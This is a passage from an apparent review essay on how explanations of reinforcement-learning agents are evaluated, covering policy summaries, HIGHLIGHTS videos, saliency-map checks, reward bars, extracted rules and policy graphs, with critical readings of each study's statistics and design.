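With the summaries built for them, the simulated learners got 67% to 100% of the test states right, while no group of participants averaged more than 45%. But in the gridworld, a learner with the wrong summary scored only 11% or 22%, below the 37% to 38% that people averaged. A designer who used the simulation to estimate how well operators could predict the agent would therefore overestimate their accuracy with one summary and underestimate it with the other.

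In HIV treatment, the imitation learning (IL) learner ranked the summaries correctly, but it predicted a 33-point advantage for the IL summary, and Lage and colleagues observed only 12 points in people. Participants who did not imitate explain some of the difference. If 78% of people had imitated as well as the learner and the rest had guessed, the advantage would have been about 26 points, still more than twice the observed one. The people who did imitate must therefore have been less accurate than the learner or have judged similarity differently.

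Getting the correct ranking also depended on the choice of learner. With the IRL learner, the HIV summaries ranked in the opposite order, with 78% for the IRL summary and 33% for the IL summary. Before the study, Lage and colleagues expected people to have difficulty using IRL in this task because the effects of the treatments are hard to follow. But the strongest reason to prefer the IL learner came from the participants' own descriptions, which a researcher using a proxy to avoid a user study would not have.

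In the gridworld, neither learner predicted the human result. The IL learner predicted a 67-point advantage for the IL summary and the IRL learner predicted a 78-point advantage for the IRL summary, but people showed a one-point difference between the two.

### Why the scores differ

Two large effects in opposite directions could cancel out in a group that uses both strategies. Based on the table, they would cancel exactly in a group of about 54% imitators and 46% goal-inferrers, but that group would average 52%, not 38%. The participants' descriptions also suggest a different mix, with 11 imitators for every 20 goal-inferrers. For that mix, the simulation predicts 42% with the IL summary and 68% with the IRL summary. If everyone with a vague description was guessing, the gap shrinks to about 11 points. A study of this size could miss that gap, so a mixture of strategies and guesswork may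 explain much of the overall result.

The simulated IRL learner got two of the nine states right with the IL summary and all nine with the IRL summary, but people who described inferring goals did no better with one summary than with the other. Lage and colleagues list every participant's answer. Of the 20 who described inferring goals, 8 had seen the IL summary and 12 the IRL summary. These groups are small, but a gap as large as the simulated learner's 78 percentage points should still be visible.

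The answers suggest why the gap did not appear. Several people with the IL summary wrote that the agent heads for the nearest blue tile and stops there. They could see the whole grid, where scattered arrows pointed towards blue tiles and the agent stopped when it reached one. The simulated learner evidently could not recover the goal from the same isolated steps, so a summary that fails for one algorithm may still be adequate for a person who can see the pattern on the grid.

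The IRL program may also misjudge demonstrations because it compares the agent's route only with routes that depart from it by a single action. Lee and colleagues point out that some of these routes, such as one that first avoids mud and later goes through it, make no sense under any reward. People are unlikely to think of such routes, so the program may overrate a demonstration that rules them out.

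People also compared states by features that the programs did not use. In the gridworld, some thought the agent was moving towards the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it navigates only by colour. In HIV treatment, some participants compared the heights of the bars and others compared the shapes of the charts. A person and a program can therefore both imitate the summary but choose different treatments. In an invented example, a new patient has three measurements of 2, 4 and 6, and the summary shows one patient with 4, 8 and 12 and another with 5, 4 and 3. A program that uses straight-line distance copies the second patient's treatment, because that patient is closer (4.2 compared with 7.5). A person who looks at shapes copies the first patient's treatment, because that patient's bars rise in the same proportions as the new patient's.

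Participants' descriptions are weak evidence of how they made their predictions. One answer in the HIV task was an unrelated passage about deontological ethics. One researcher sorted the answers into categories and another checked the result, but similar answers sometimes ended up in different categories. For example, one participant who decided by the surrounding arrows was classed as imitating, while another who looked at the arrows around the boxes was classed as having no clear strategy. The full list labels 14 gridworld answers as imitation, but the statistical comparison includes only 11.

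The 39-point advantage of the goal-inferrers may also have little to do with strategy. Lage and colleagues did not assign people to strategies. Participants who had noticed that the agent goes to blue tiles could say so, while those who had noticed nothing had to describe something else. The group averages imply that the other 55 gridworld participants scored about 27%, the same as the people who described imitation. The overall average of 37% to 38% therefore combines about a quarter of participants who largely understood the agent with a majority who did only slightly better than chance. Even if a simulated learner predicted that average correctly, the average would hide this split.

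Finally, the study used only one summary of each kind in each environment. People who saw the HIV IL summary did better, but this could partly be due to its particular 12 charts. The IRL summary also presented its charts in runs of three, which may have made matching harder. Showing each group several summaries of the same kind would have helped to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the individual summary.

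Lage and colleagues suggest that people imitate more when a task is unfamiliar. Their study cannot test this, because the two tasks also differed in how they displayed the states and in how easily people could work out the effects of an action. They recommend involving users in constructing summaries, because even people doing the same task learn in different ways.

### Learners with prior beliefs

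Neither of these learners has any expectations about the agent before it sees the summary, but people often do. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein propose a learner with prior beliefs in a paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, the workshop proceedings mentioned earlier. Their method represents the user's current belief as a sample of possible rewards R̃ and gives a high score to actions that this belief makes surprising:

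score(s, a) = P(a | s, R*) / average over the sample of P(a | s, R̃)

An action's score is its probability under the agent's true reward, R*, divided by its average probability under a sample of rewards drawn from the simulated user's belief. Suppose a robot with 15% battery turns back to its charger. Turning back has probability 0.9 under the true reward. The user believes that the robot puts deliveries first, so the three rewards in the sample give probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.2. The score is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. If the robot drives straight along a clear road with a full battery, all the rewards give 0.9 and the score is 1. The program plans a sequence of actions with a high total score, shows it to the simulated user, and updates the user's belief by Bayes' rule.

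This method samples from a continuous range of rewards, so unlike the method of Huang and colleagues, it needs no fixed list of candidates and avoids calculations that grow with the length of that list. In a small gridworld with three goals, it gave the simulated user more accurate beliefs about the rewards than ordinary demonstrations of good behaviour did.

Choudhury and colleagues did not test the method on people or compare it with other teaching methods. Their simulated user learns exactly as the selection program assumes, as in the matched condition of Lage and colleagues, where simulated learners scored far higher than people did. The method also assumes the user's prior belief rather than measuring what a real user expects.

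An earlier Bayesian method does try to measure it. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, give users short quizzes about a robot and infer from the answers which of 24 or 32 candidate policies they have in mind. Their model also allows for people who misunderstand an example. If p is the probability that the user understands it, then

new belief = p × (belief after a Bayesian update) + (1 − p) × (old belief)

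Suppose a user gives the true policy a probability of 0.2, and an example would raise this to 0.33 if the user understood it. With p = 0.5, the model raises it only to about 0.27. The program starts with p = 0.5 and then sets it to the share of quiz questions the user has answered correctly.

About three quizzes of four questions each were enough to estimate simulated users' beliefs well, but the estimates were much less reliable with people. Qian and colleagues told 33 online participants the robot's objective to give them a known belief, then tried to recover that belief from three quizzes. In a rescue task, the program identified the correct policy for 12 people and a nearly identical one for another 7. In a navigation task, it identified the correct policy for 2 and a nearly identical one for another 12. The program may not account for all of the errors, because participants answered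 only about half of the navigation questions correctly, and many apparently did not hold the belief that the researchers had tried to give them.

Personalised summaries nevertheless seem to have helped. In a second study, with 30 students, half saw examples chosen for their own estimated beliefs and half saw examples chosen without regard to beliefs. Everyone learned one policy and then a changed version of it. When ranking the robot's objectives by priority, the personalised group scored 86% in the navigation task and 88% in the rescue task, compared with 71% and 77% for the others. The personalised group also predicted the robot's individual actions better, but Qian and colleagues describe only the improvement on objectives as significant. With 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit for action prediction, the ability that a simulated learner's accuracy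 is supposed to represent.

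## Highlight videos and saliency maps of game-playing agents

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) summarizes an agent's behavior in a short video without the simulated learner that the summaries in the previous section required. Its program finds the moments when a wrong move would be most harmful, by the agent's own estimates, and joins them together. Researchers still compare new methods with *HIGHLIGHTS*, as in the user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

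### How HIGHLIGHTS picks a moment

Many agents trained by reinforcement learning keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward they will get if they take action a in state s and follow their policy from then on. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

The table gives invented values for two states in Pac-Man. A power pellet lets Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a short time.

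| State | Up | Right | Down | Left | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost immediately to the left | 300 | 295 | 290 | 20 | 280 | 5 |
| Power pellet above, ghosts some way off | 400 | 340 | 330 | 320 | 80 | 60 |

The first state scores 3.5 times as high as the second, although any viewer would guess that Pac-Man won't walk into the ghost. The second state is more revealing, because a viewer can't tell in advance whether this agent goes for power pellets, but the video may not include it. The formula measures how much is at stake for the agent, and a viewer may learn little from a high-stakes moment.

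Amir and Amir concede that the formula works badly when there are many actions, because the agent never seriously considers the worst one. Later studies used a version of Pac-Man with nine joystick actions and replaced the worst action in the formula with the second best, which reverses the order of the two states in the table. This change doesn't always help. In a corridor with a ghost on one side there are only two moves, so both formulas give the same large gap for an escape that everyone expects.

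The program plays 50 games and keeps the five most important moments, each as a clip of 40 states. Narrow escapes tend to look alike and could fill the whole video, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the importance of each new moment only with that of the most similar moment already chosen. Suppose the video is full, its least important clip shows a power pellet and scores 80 for importance, and the program comes across an escape that scores 270. The basic version replaces the pellet clip with the escape, while HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new escape with an earlier one that scored 280, rejects the new one and keeps the pellet clip.

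### Choosing the better player

Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The trained agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants watched videos of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose the one they wanted to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

In the first experiment, 40 people saw three kinds of video: clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, clips chosen at random, and the first clips of the game. HIGHLIGHTS multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 2.4 compared with random clips and by 12 compared with the first clips. An odds ratio of 2.4 would raise a 60% chance of a correct choice to 78%. The paper reports p = 0.001 for the comparison with random clips, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.008, which is still significant. The first clips were misleading, apparently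 because the best agent took more risks early on and people mistook this for bad play.

In the second experiment, with 48 new people, the odds were three times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and five times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS only for the two weakest agents, which were the hardest pair to tell apart.

This is better evidence than most in this field, because random clips provide a baseline, which the study by Lage and colleagues lacked. But it covers only one task, choosing the better agent. A person can see that one Pac-Man is better at catching ghosts without being able to predict where it will turn next, and Amir and Amir leave prediction to future work. Confidence was also a poor measure of accuracy. In the first experiment, people chose between the middle and best agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than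 with random clips, but they were no more confident in their choice.

Another problem is that the importance scores come from the agent itself. A badly trained agent may give a dangerous situation a low score, so the video could omit the moments that would have warned the viewer.

### Saliency maps and the checks on them

A highlight video shows what an agent does but not what it is responding to. Saliency maps are meant to show this by laying a heat map over the picture the agent receives, marking the pixels that mattered most for its decision. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes three ways of computing them: disturbing parts of the picture, calculating gradients (how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each pixel), and reading the weights of an attention mechanism inside the network. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) objected that researchers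 often used such maps to explain agents' behaviour when it was unclear whether the maps could support those explanations.

Occlusion Sensitivity is the simplest of the methods that disturb the picture. It covers one patch at a time with a black square and records how far the value of the chosen action falls:

S(patch) = Q(original picture, chosen action) − Q(covered picture, chosen action)

If covering a ghost lowers the value from 300 to 180, the ghost scores 120. If covering a distant pellet lowers it to 297, the pellet scores 3.

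*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods of this kind on agents for four Atari games. The first check replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the map each time. A map that looks the same afterwards cannot depend on what the agent learned. Most methods passed. The exception was Noise Sensitivity, which blurs parts of the picture and adds up the changes in the values of all the actions. Its maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer affects the decision most directly. Counting only the change in the chosen action's value largely fixed this. Passing the check is a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the network and still mark the wrong things.

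The second check, insertion, reverses the Deletion score used for image classifiers. It starts with a fully obscured picture and uncovers about 1.2% of it at a time, beginning with the pixels that the map ranks highest. If the map is right, the agent's output should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues obscured the picture with either black or random noise. They measured both the Q-value, which combines how well the game is going with how good the action is, and the advantage, which isolates the action. The table shows the average areas for Pac-Man with three of the methods and with a map drawn at random.

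| What the check measures | Occlusion Sensitivity | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Q-value, noise | 0.54 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

The best method changes from row to row, and on the last two rows Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA do worse than a random map. Some of this reflects a real difference in what the maps show. For example, the on-screen score is a good indicator of how the game is going but almost no help in deciding where to turn next. In the maps that Huber and colleagues inspected, SARFA did not mark the score, while the other methods regularly did.

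The effect of colour on the scores is harder to defend. When Huber and colleagues changed the squares in Occlusion Sensitivity from black to grey, its Q-value score rose from 0.54 to 2.98 when the test used noise, while its scores when the test used black fell to roughly the level of a random map. The test was therefore partly measuring whether it altered the picture in the same way as the method. Careless tuning is unlikely to explain the inconsistency, because they had tried 4,918 parameter settings and chosen among them by insertion score.

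The benchmark also includes an incidental test of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. To save time during tuning, Huber and colleagues wanted ten states that would give the same ranking of parameter settings as 1,000 states. The states from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did this well only when the team required them to be very different from one another. With a looser requirement, they did worse than random states. Moments that help people choose between two agents can therefore be a poor sample of what an agent usually does.

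### Disturbing the critical steps

A similar check exists for explanations that mark critical moments in a game. *RICE* (2024) describes one method of finding them, StateMask, which trains a second network to decide at each step whether to interfere with the agent:

action = the agent's own choice if the mask is 0, or a random action if the mask is 1

Training adjusts the mask, which replaces some of the agent's actions with random ones, to keep the total reward as close as possible to what the agent gets undisturbed. A mask that replaced no actions would achieve this trivially, so training must also encourage replacements. The steps where the mask still keeps the agent's action count as critical, because a random action there would lower the total reward.

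To test the result, researchers force the agent to act at random during the marked steps and measure how much reward it loses. They apply the same kind of test to EDGE, an earlier method for finding critical steps. Suppose an agent normally earns 500 points, but earns 200 when it acts at random during ten marked steps and 420 when it does so during ten randomly chosen steps. It loses 300 points in the first case and 80 in the second. The comparison with randomly chosen steps is necessary because almost any interference reduces the agent's reward.

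A large difference shows that the agent's reward depends on acting well at the marked steps. This is good evidence that the marking describes the agent accurately, but it is weaker evidence for StateMask than it looks, because StateMask is trained to find nearly the same thing that the test measures.

The test's score is not evidence that a viewer has understood anything. In the first of the two Pac-Man states, a random move would lose about 74 points on average (300 minus the mean of the four values), and in the second about 53. The test therefore also favours the state where the right move is obvious. It would give a list of step numbers the same score as a video of those steps, since both mark the same moments, but nobody could learn the agent's habits from the list.

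### Highlights and saliency maps in front of people

*Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) combines such computed checks with three user studies. In the first, 133 people recruited online watched videos of three Pac-Man agents. One agent had learned from the normal game score, one from rewards for power pellets only, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Each of four groups of 33 or 34 people saw either moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or random ones, with or without a green saliency map.

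Participants named up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct objects and losing them for wrong ones. They also described each strategy in their own words and chose the better player in each of three pairs of agents.

| Video | Object score, all three agents | Correct choice of player |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments with map | 0.73 | 65% |
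| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with map | 2.55 | 71% |

Without saliency maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved both the object scores (p = 0.008) and the choice of player (p = 0.014). People who saw random moments chose barely better than chance. With saliency maps, the improvement in object scores was very clear, but the improvement in the choice of player was not significant.

The saliency maps had no significant benefit in any test. The closest results were for the choice of player among people who saw random moments (p = 0.062) and the written descriptions among people who saw highlights (p = 0.088). But the tests were evidently one-sided and could detect only improvement, and two-sided tests would roughly double these p-values. The one-sided tests also missed a possible harm. For the object scores with random moments, the test for improvement gave p = 0.965, so a test for harm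 would have given about 0.035. One such result among several tests is weak evidence, but the paper should have mentioned the drop from 1.50 to 0.73.

The method behind these maps traces the agent's output back through the layers of the network, so it was not among the five in the benchmark. The randomisation check had already shown that the maps depended on what the network had learned, but too little on its last layers, so they hardly distinguished one action from another.

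Even a perfect map might not have helped participants identify which objects mattered to each agent, because all three agents seem to have attended mainly to the area around Pac-Man, whatever their goal. People who saw the maps were more likely to notice this, which suggests that the maps conveyed something, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that seeks power pellets from one that avoids ghosts. In pilot studies, some people misread scattered highlights as a sign of a thorough player, when the agent had not yet learned where to look. Fewer than a third of participants' justifications mentioned the highlighting.

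Other researchers have tested two of the benchmarked methods with people. One is SARFA, which did best in the benchmark at identifying what mattered for the action. In *Explain Your Move* (2019), it beat earlier methods on chess in both automated tests and human studies. Participants solved chess puzzles with the relevant pieces highlighted, which tests whether a saliency map gives good hints about chess rather than whether it helps people predict the program. One of the automated tests compared the highlighted pieces with those marked by human experts. Huber and colleagues point out that this measures agreement with experts, not fidelity to the agent.

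Noise Sensitivity, which did worst in the randomisation check, also proved useful to people. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) recounts a study by the method's inventors in which non-experts used the maps to spot agents that had learned to rely on hint pixels planted in the picture. A viewer can notice that an agent is attending to the wrong part of the screen without a map specific to one action.

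### Reward bars

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the saliency maps with bars that split each Q-value into the types of reward the agent expects:

Q(s, a) = sum over reward types c of Q_c(s, a)

Suppose a driving agent values a lane change at 12, of which 9 comes from rewards for changing lanes, 2 from rewards for speed and 1 from rewards for being in the right-hand lane. It values speeding up at 11, with 3, 7 and 1 coming from the same rewards. It changes lanes, and the bars show that the rewards for changing lanes made the difference. The agent is built to choose by these sums, so the bars show the numbers it uses and don't need an insertion test.

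Septon and colleagues ran one study with four highway-driving agents and another with three Pac-Man agents. The agents had learned from different rewards, and participants had to work out each agent's priorities. In each study, one group saw bars with HIGHLIGHTS moments, one saw bars with moments the agent often encounters, and two saw the same kinds of moments without bars. The bars helped more than HIGHLIGHTS did in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS helped in Pac-Man, and combining the two helped further when an agent's preferences differed only slightly.

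This looks like a success for faithfulness, and Huber similarly concludes from the three studies in the dissertation that explanations built into an agent did better than those computed afterwards. But the task favored the bars, because participants were asked which rewards an agent prioritizes, and the bars show expected rewards broken down by type. For Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues even determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars display. This comes close to label leakage. The bars were also not the only difference between the groups, since people with bars saw still images and people without them saw short videos. Whether the bars help people predict an agent's next move is a separate question.

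### Two explanations at once

Anderson and colleagues built a simple strategy game in which an agent made 14 decisions. In a laboratory, 124 people predicted the agent's actions during the game and afterwards described how the agent worked. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither.

Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. Yet in some situations the same group predicted the agent's next action worse than all the others, including the people with no explanation. They also reported a disproportionately high mental workload, which Anderson and colleagues measured with a standard questionnaire developed at NASA. This workload could plausibly explain the worse predictions, since people who have to reconcile a heat map with a set of bars have less attention left for the decision itself.

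Scoring each component separately could not have predicted this. Insertion, randomisation and step removal all run on the agent alone, so adding a second explanation does not change the score of the first. The bars were as faithful in the combined group as on their own.

The result also depends on which human measure a researcher picks, and Gyevnar and Towers try to make that choice more deliberate. Besides predicting the next action, they suggest asking people to pick the agent's overall goal from a list, to name its next sub-goal, or to say what would have to change in a state for the agent to act differently. Goals are easy to score, but researchers must train a separate agent for each one, and an explanation that states the goal gives the answer away. Sub-goals suit long games, but nobody has an objective way to determine an agent's sub-goal. Checking the smallest change that would alter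 an action takes a lot of computation. When people work alongside an agent, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring how well the team completes its task and how often the partners get in each other's way.

They also recommend recording how long people take to answer. Response times are noisy, but they take almost no effort to collect, and they could reveal an overload like the one in Anderson and colleagues' combined group even when accuracy does not drop.

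## Rules, trees and graphs that imitate an agent

A saliency map or a highlight video can't choose an action, so finding out what it lets someone predict takes a person or a simulated learner. Other explanations can be run as policies themselves. A list of if-then rules, a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action) or a graph of typical situations takes a state and returns an action, and a program can compare that action with the agent's:

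fidelity = (1 / |S|) × Σ 1[ π_E(s) = π(s) ]

S is the set of test states, π is the agent's policy, and π_E is the explanation run as a policy. The bracket equals 1 when both policies choose the same action and 0 otherwise. This is the accuracy term of the general score, with the explanation itself as the learner.

### Which states go into the score

Common situations can dominate an average, as they did in the robot's log. A further problem with imitators is that their mistakes change which states come next. Suppose a set of rules matches a car's steering program in 98% of the states that the program itself reaches. After the rules' first mistake, the car drifts into positions that the program never visits, where the rules match it only 40% of the time. If the rules steer for 100 steps, they spend an average of about 43 in familiar states and 57 in unfamiliar ones, so their fidelity over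 the whole drive is about 65%. Both figures are correct, but the 98% measures how well the rules account for the program's behavior, while the 65% includes situations that arise only because the rules are driving.

Like the general score, fidelity needs a baseline. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted trees to several game-playing agents, one of which had learned to make the same move in Pac-Man whatever happened. Its tree was a single leaf and agreed with the agent in all 173,506 recorded states. This result is useful for understanding the agent, but it isn't evidence that the method can explain more complex behavior.

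### Turning text into rules

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to explanations in ordinary language. One of the paper's agents tilts mobile-phone antennas up or down to improve reception, and an operator can ask it "When will you uptilt?" The answer lists alternative conditions joined by "or", such as low signal strength combined with low throughput and a high tilt.

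The program uses a language model only to turn the question into a database query, which retrieves the recorded states in which the agent took that action. It then replaces each number with a level, such as low or high, and groups similar states into clusters. Within a cluster, it keeps the most common combinations of levels until they account for a set share of the cluster, usually 70%. A feature goes into the condition only if it has the same level in every combination kept. For example, if signal strength is always low but interference varies, the condition includes only signal strength.

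To test the text, Terra and colleagues collect the conditions for every action and turn each into a weighted rule. Suppose a condition listed under both tilting up and doing nothing holds in 50 recorded states, and the agent tilted up in 30 of them and did nothing in 20. The condition then counts 0.6 towards tilting up and 0.4 towards doing nothing. A program adds up the weights of all the matching conditions and picks the action with the highest total. If no other condition matches, the program tilts up in all 50 states and is wrong in 20.

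The text includes no instructions for any of this, so a reader who finds the same condition under two actions has to settle the conflict some other way. Terra and colleagues tried four ways of setting the weights, and average accuracy ranged from 60.3% to 68.3% although the numbers of conditions and duplicates stayed the same. The choice of voting scheme therefore changed the fidelity score by up to 8 points.

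### States that no rule covers

Some states match no condition, because the program discarded rare combinations or never saw them. Terra and colleagues report the share of such states as a measure of coverage (lower is better). For these states, the program chooses an action using the closest condition by straight-line distance. The accuracy figures include these guesses, which a reader of the text would find hard to reproduce.

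The program imitated the agent less accurately when it covered every state than when it left some uncovered. When it kept only the most common 10% of each cluster, 14.2% of states were uncovered and accuracy was 64.6%. At 70%, only 3.7% were uncovered and accuracy rose to 67.4%. When it kept everything, no state was uncovered, but accuracy fell to 63.1%. Terra and colleagues suspect that the rare combinations are outliers. The way conditions are built probably contributes too, because a single unusual state can remove a feature from a condition, and enough such states leave a condition that applies to almost everything.

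Autonomous Policy Explanation (APE), the older method used for comparison, always includes every recorded state. In two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill, every combination of low and high values appeared under at least one action, so APE could not produce any explanation.

### Accuracy, recall and F1

Accuracy is fidelity on the recorded states. Recall is computed for each action separately, as the share of the agent's uses of that action that the rules reproduce. Precision is the share of the rules' uses of an action that match the agent, and F1 combines the two:

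F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In an invented example, an antenna agent holds still in 80 of 100 states, tilts up in 10 and tilts down in 10. The rules that imitate it correctly predict 78 of the holds, 5 of the upward tilts and 2 of the downward tilts. They predict upward tilts for the other two holds and holds for the other 13 tilts.

| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
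| Hold | 97.5% | 85.7% | 91.2% |
| Tilt up | 50.0% | 71.4% | 58.8% |
| Tilt down | 20.0% | 100.0% | 33.3% |
| Average over actions | 55.8% | 85.7% | 61.1% |

Accuracy is 85%, only 5 points better than the rule "always hold". But that rule's average recall is 33.3%, so recall separates the two much more clearly. Terra and colleagues evidently average over actions in the same way, because their recall differs from their accuracy. Recall weighted by how often each action occurs would always equal accuracy.

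The difference matters in their hill-climbing task, which has three actions. With two levels per feature, the rules reached 87.9% accuracy but only 62.7% recall. Rules that reproduced two of the actions 94% of the time and never chose the third would score about the same. With five levels, accuracy and recall both reached 91.6%, a gain of less than 4 points in accuracy but 29 in recall.

All these scores were measured on the same recorded states used to derive the rules, and one refinement adjusts the boundaries between levels to raise F1 on those states. Scores on separate test states would probably be lower, though it is hard to guess by how much.

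### The reward the rules earn

Terra and colleagues also let the rules control the system and measured the reward. In hill climbing, the five-level rules averaged −68.8 on a scale where −100 means never reaching the top, so they succeeded at least some of the time. The rules did badly in pole balancing and in landing a spacecraft, which Terra and colleagues attributed to mistakes in a few critical states. These runs used random seeds 0 to 9. The recordings that supplied data for the rules also used seeds counting up from 0, so the rules were apparently tested from starting positions already in that data.

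For the antennas, the sets of rules that agreed with the agent more often earned less.

| Policy | Conditions | Accuracy | Reward over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | – | 11.08 |
| Two-level rules, adjusted to reduce duplicates | 16.8 | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| APE | 17.0 | 72.0% | 10.54 |
| Six-level rules, adjusted to raise F1 | 20.0 | 80.2% | 10.10 |
| Six-level rules | 21.4 | 78.9% | 9.94 |

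The differences are small, and the comparison does not include an antenna that stays where it is, so it is unclear how much of the reward, if any, depends on choosing well.

*ReShap* has a more extreme case in the spacecraft task. A decision tree agreed with one agent in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of the agent's reward. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action, agreed in 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of the reward. Qian and colleagues conclude that reward should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That is reasonable for someone who wants to replace the agent with something transparent, but it seems backwards for someone who wants to understand the agent, because a policy that earns almost twice the agent's reward must be doing something different.

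### Similar names for different measures

In a policy graph, each node is a group of states and each arrow is an action that leads from one node to another. Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021) turned such a graph into a second agent and compared its behaviour with the original's, which is the same kind of test as running extracted rules. But a graph also shows where each action is likely to lead, which action fidelity doesn't measure. A graph could therefore match every action the agent takes and still mislead people about whether the agent will reach its goal.

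*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) extracts logical rules from an agent's behaviour, using human-defined features, and proposes several measures for them. One of these, the activation rate, is how closely the rules match what the agent does, so despite its name it is closer to fidelity than to a count of how often rules apply. The paper uses it to compare actions, for instance to find those on which the agent behaves most consistently.

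Their feature coverage measures how much each feature affects the agent's decisions. It is largely unrelated to the coverage in Terra and colleagues' paper, which counts states without a matching rule, and to the coverage of driving strategies that helped passengers in the study by Huang and colleagues. The rule "if the battery is low, go to the charger; otherwise carry on" applies to every state but uses only one feature, while a rule that uses ten sensor readings may apply to almost no states. Which of these rules has higher coverage therefore depends on the definition.

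Veronese and colleagues want measures that don't depend on a particular group of users, and they use theirs partly to track how an agent's policy changes during training. This is sensible for developers, but it doesn't show whether anyone can understand the rules.

### Policy graphs in front of people

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) computed fidelity and ran user studies. Their agent moves towards a goal while avoiding obstacles, and their policy graph adds estimates of the agent's expected reward and collision risk to each node. They then attacked the agent by forcing harmful actions on it in risky states, and protected it with one of three safety methods.

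The graph predicted 63.4% of the agent's actions when it was not under attack and 42.8% when it was. An agent that is sometimes forced to act against its own policy is harder to summarise by any method, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the graph is worse. Fidelity was lower still for the three protected agents, between 31.7% and 34.3%. The actions in this environment are continuous, so the scores also depend on how finely the comparison divides them.

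Shefin and colleagues measured whether the graph correctly showed which policy was in charge, the ordinary one or the safety one. The score was 94.7% for one protected agent and 59.2% for another, but the first agent hardly ever used its safety policy, so always answering "the ordinary one" would also have scored well. The paper's introduction claims errors below 33.5% for the risk estimates, but the reported errors range from 33.2% to 62.8%, and only one of the five agents has an error below 33.5%.

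In the user studies, 270 people saw either the two estimates alone, an ordinary policy graph or the combined xSRL graph. They said what the agent would probably do in a high-risk state and why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

| Agent | Action fidelity of the xSRL graph | People's accuracy with xSRL |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked, no protection | 42.8% | 60.4% |
| Protected by AdvExRL | 34.3% | 81.1% |
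| Protected by RRL-MF | 31.7% | 78.9% |
| Protected by SQRL | 32.4% | 72.2% |

People did worst on the agent whose graph had the highest fidelity of the four. This suggests that a fidelity score for single actions is a poor guide to whether people can answer broader questions about an agent. It isn't good evidence that fidelity is useless, because the agents differed in much more than fidelity and only one of the three questions was about actions. Participants had also watched videos of the agent failing without protection and succeeding with it, which may have revealed some answers.

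Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combined graph works best. For the protected agents, people answered 77.4% of questions correctly with it, compared with 73.7% with the ordinary graph and 68.9% with the estimates alone. With 90 people per explanation and three questions each, the gap between the two graphs is 10 answers out of 270, which chance could easily produce. For the unprotected agents, the two graphs tied at 60.4%. As in the study by Lage and colleagues, no group went without an explanation.

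One figure in the breakdown by agent is probably wrong. The breakdown gives the ordinary graph 80%, 40.2% and 73.3% for the three protected agents, which averages 64.5%, not the reported 73.7%. The reported average would be right if the second figure were 67.8%. The 40.2% makes the combined graph look almost twice as good as the ordinary graph for that agent.

### Reading the tree or predicting the agent

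Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, asked people to work with the imitator itself. A neural network first reduces the Pac-Man screen to 16 numbers. The program then computes a Shapley value for each number, which is its average contribution to the agent's output when added to different combinations of the others. It sorts the states into nine clusters by these values, one for each possible action, and looks for a state on the border between each pair of clusters, which gives 36 states. It then gets the agent's action in each of these states and fits a decision tree to the results.

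Border states are a reasonable place to look for a rule's limits, but they may not resemble the states the agent usually encounters. The follow-up paper, *ReShap*, instead fits the tree to all the states recorded while the agent played. Qian and Zhao's own results had already shown that agreement and performance are only loosely connected. One regression model agreed with its agent 82.9% of the time and played badly, while a tree for another game agreed 54.7% of the time and outscored its agent.

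Thirty people trained in reinforcement learning then saw the Pac-Man tree and four game states, and worked out an action for each state. Qian and Zhao timed them and asked how much they trusted the tree. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's action, whether or not it matched the agent's.

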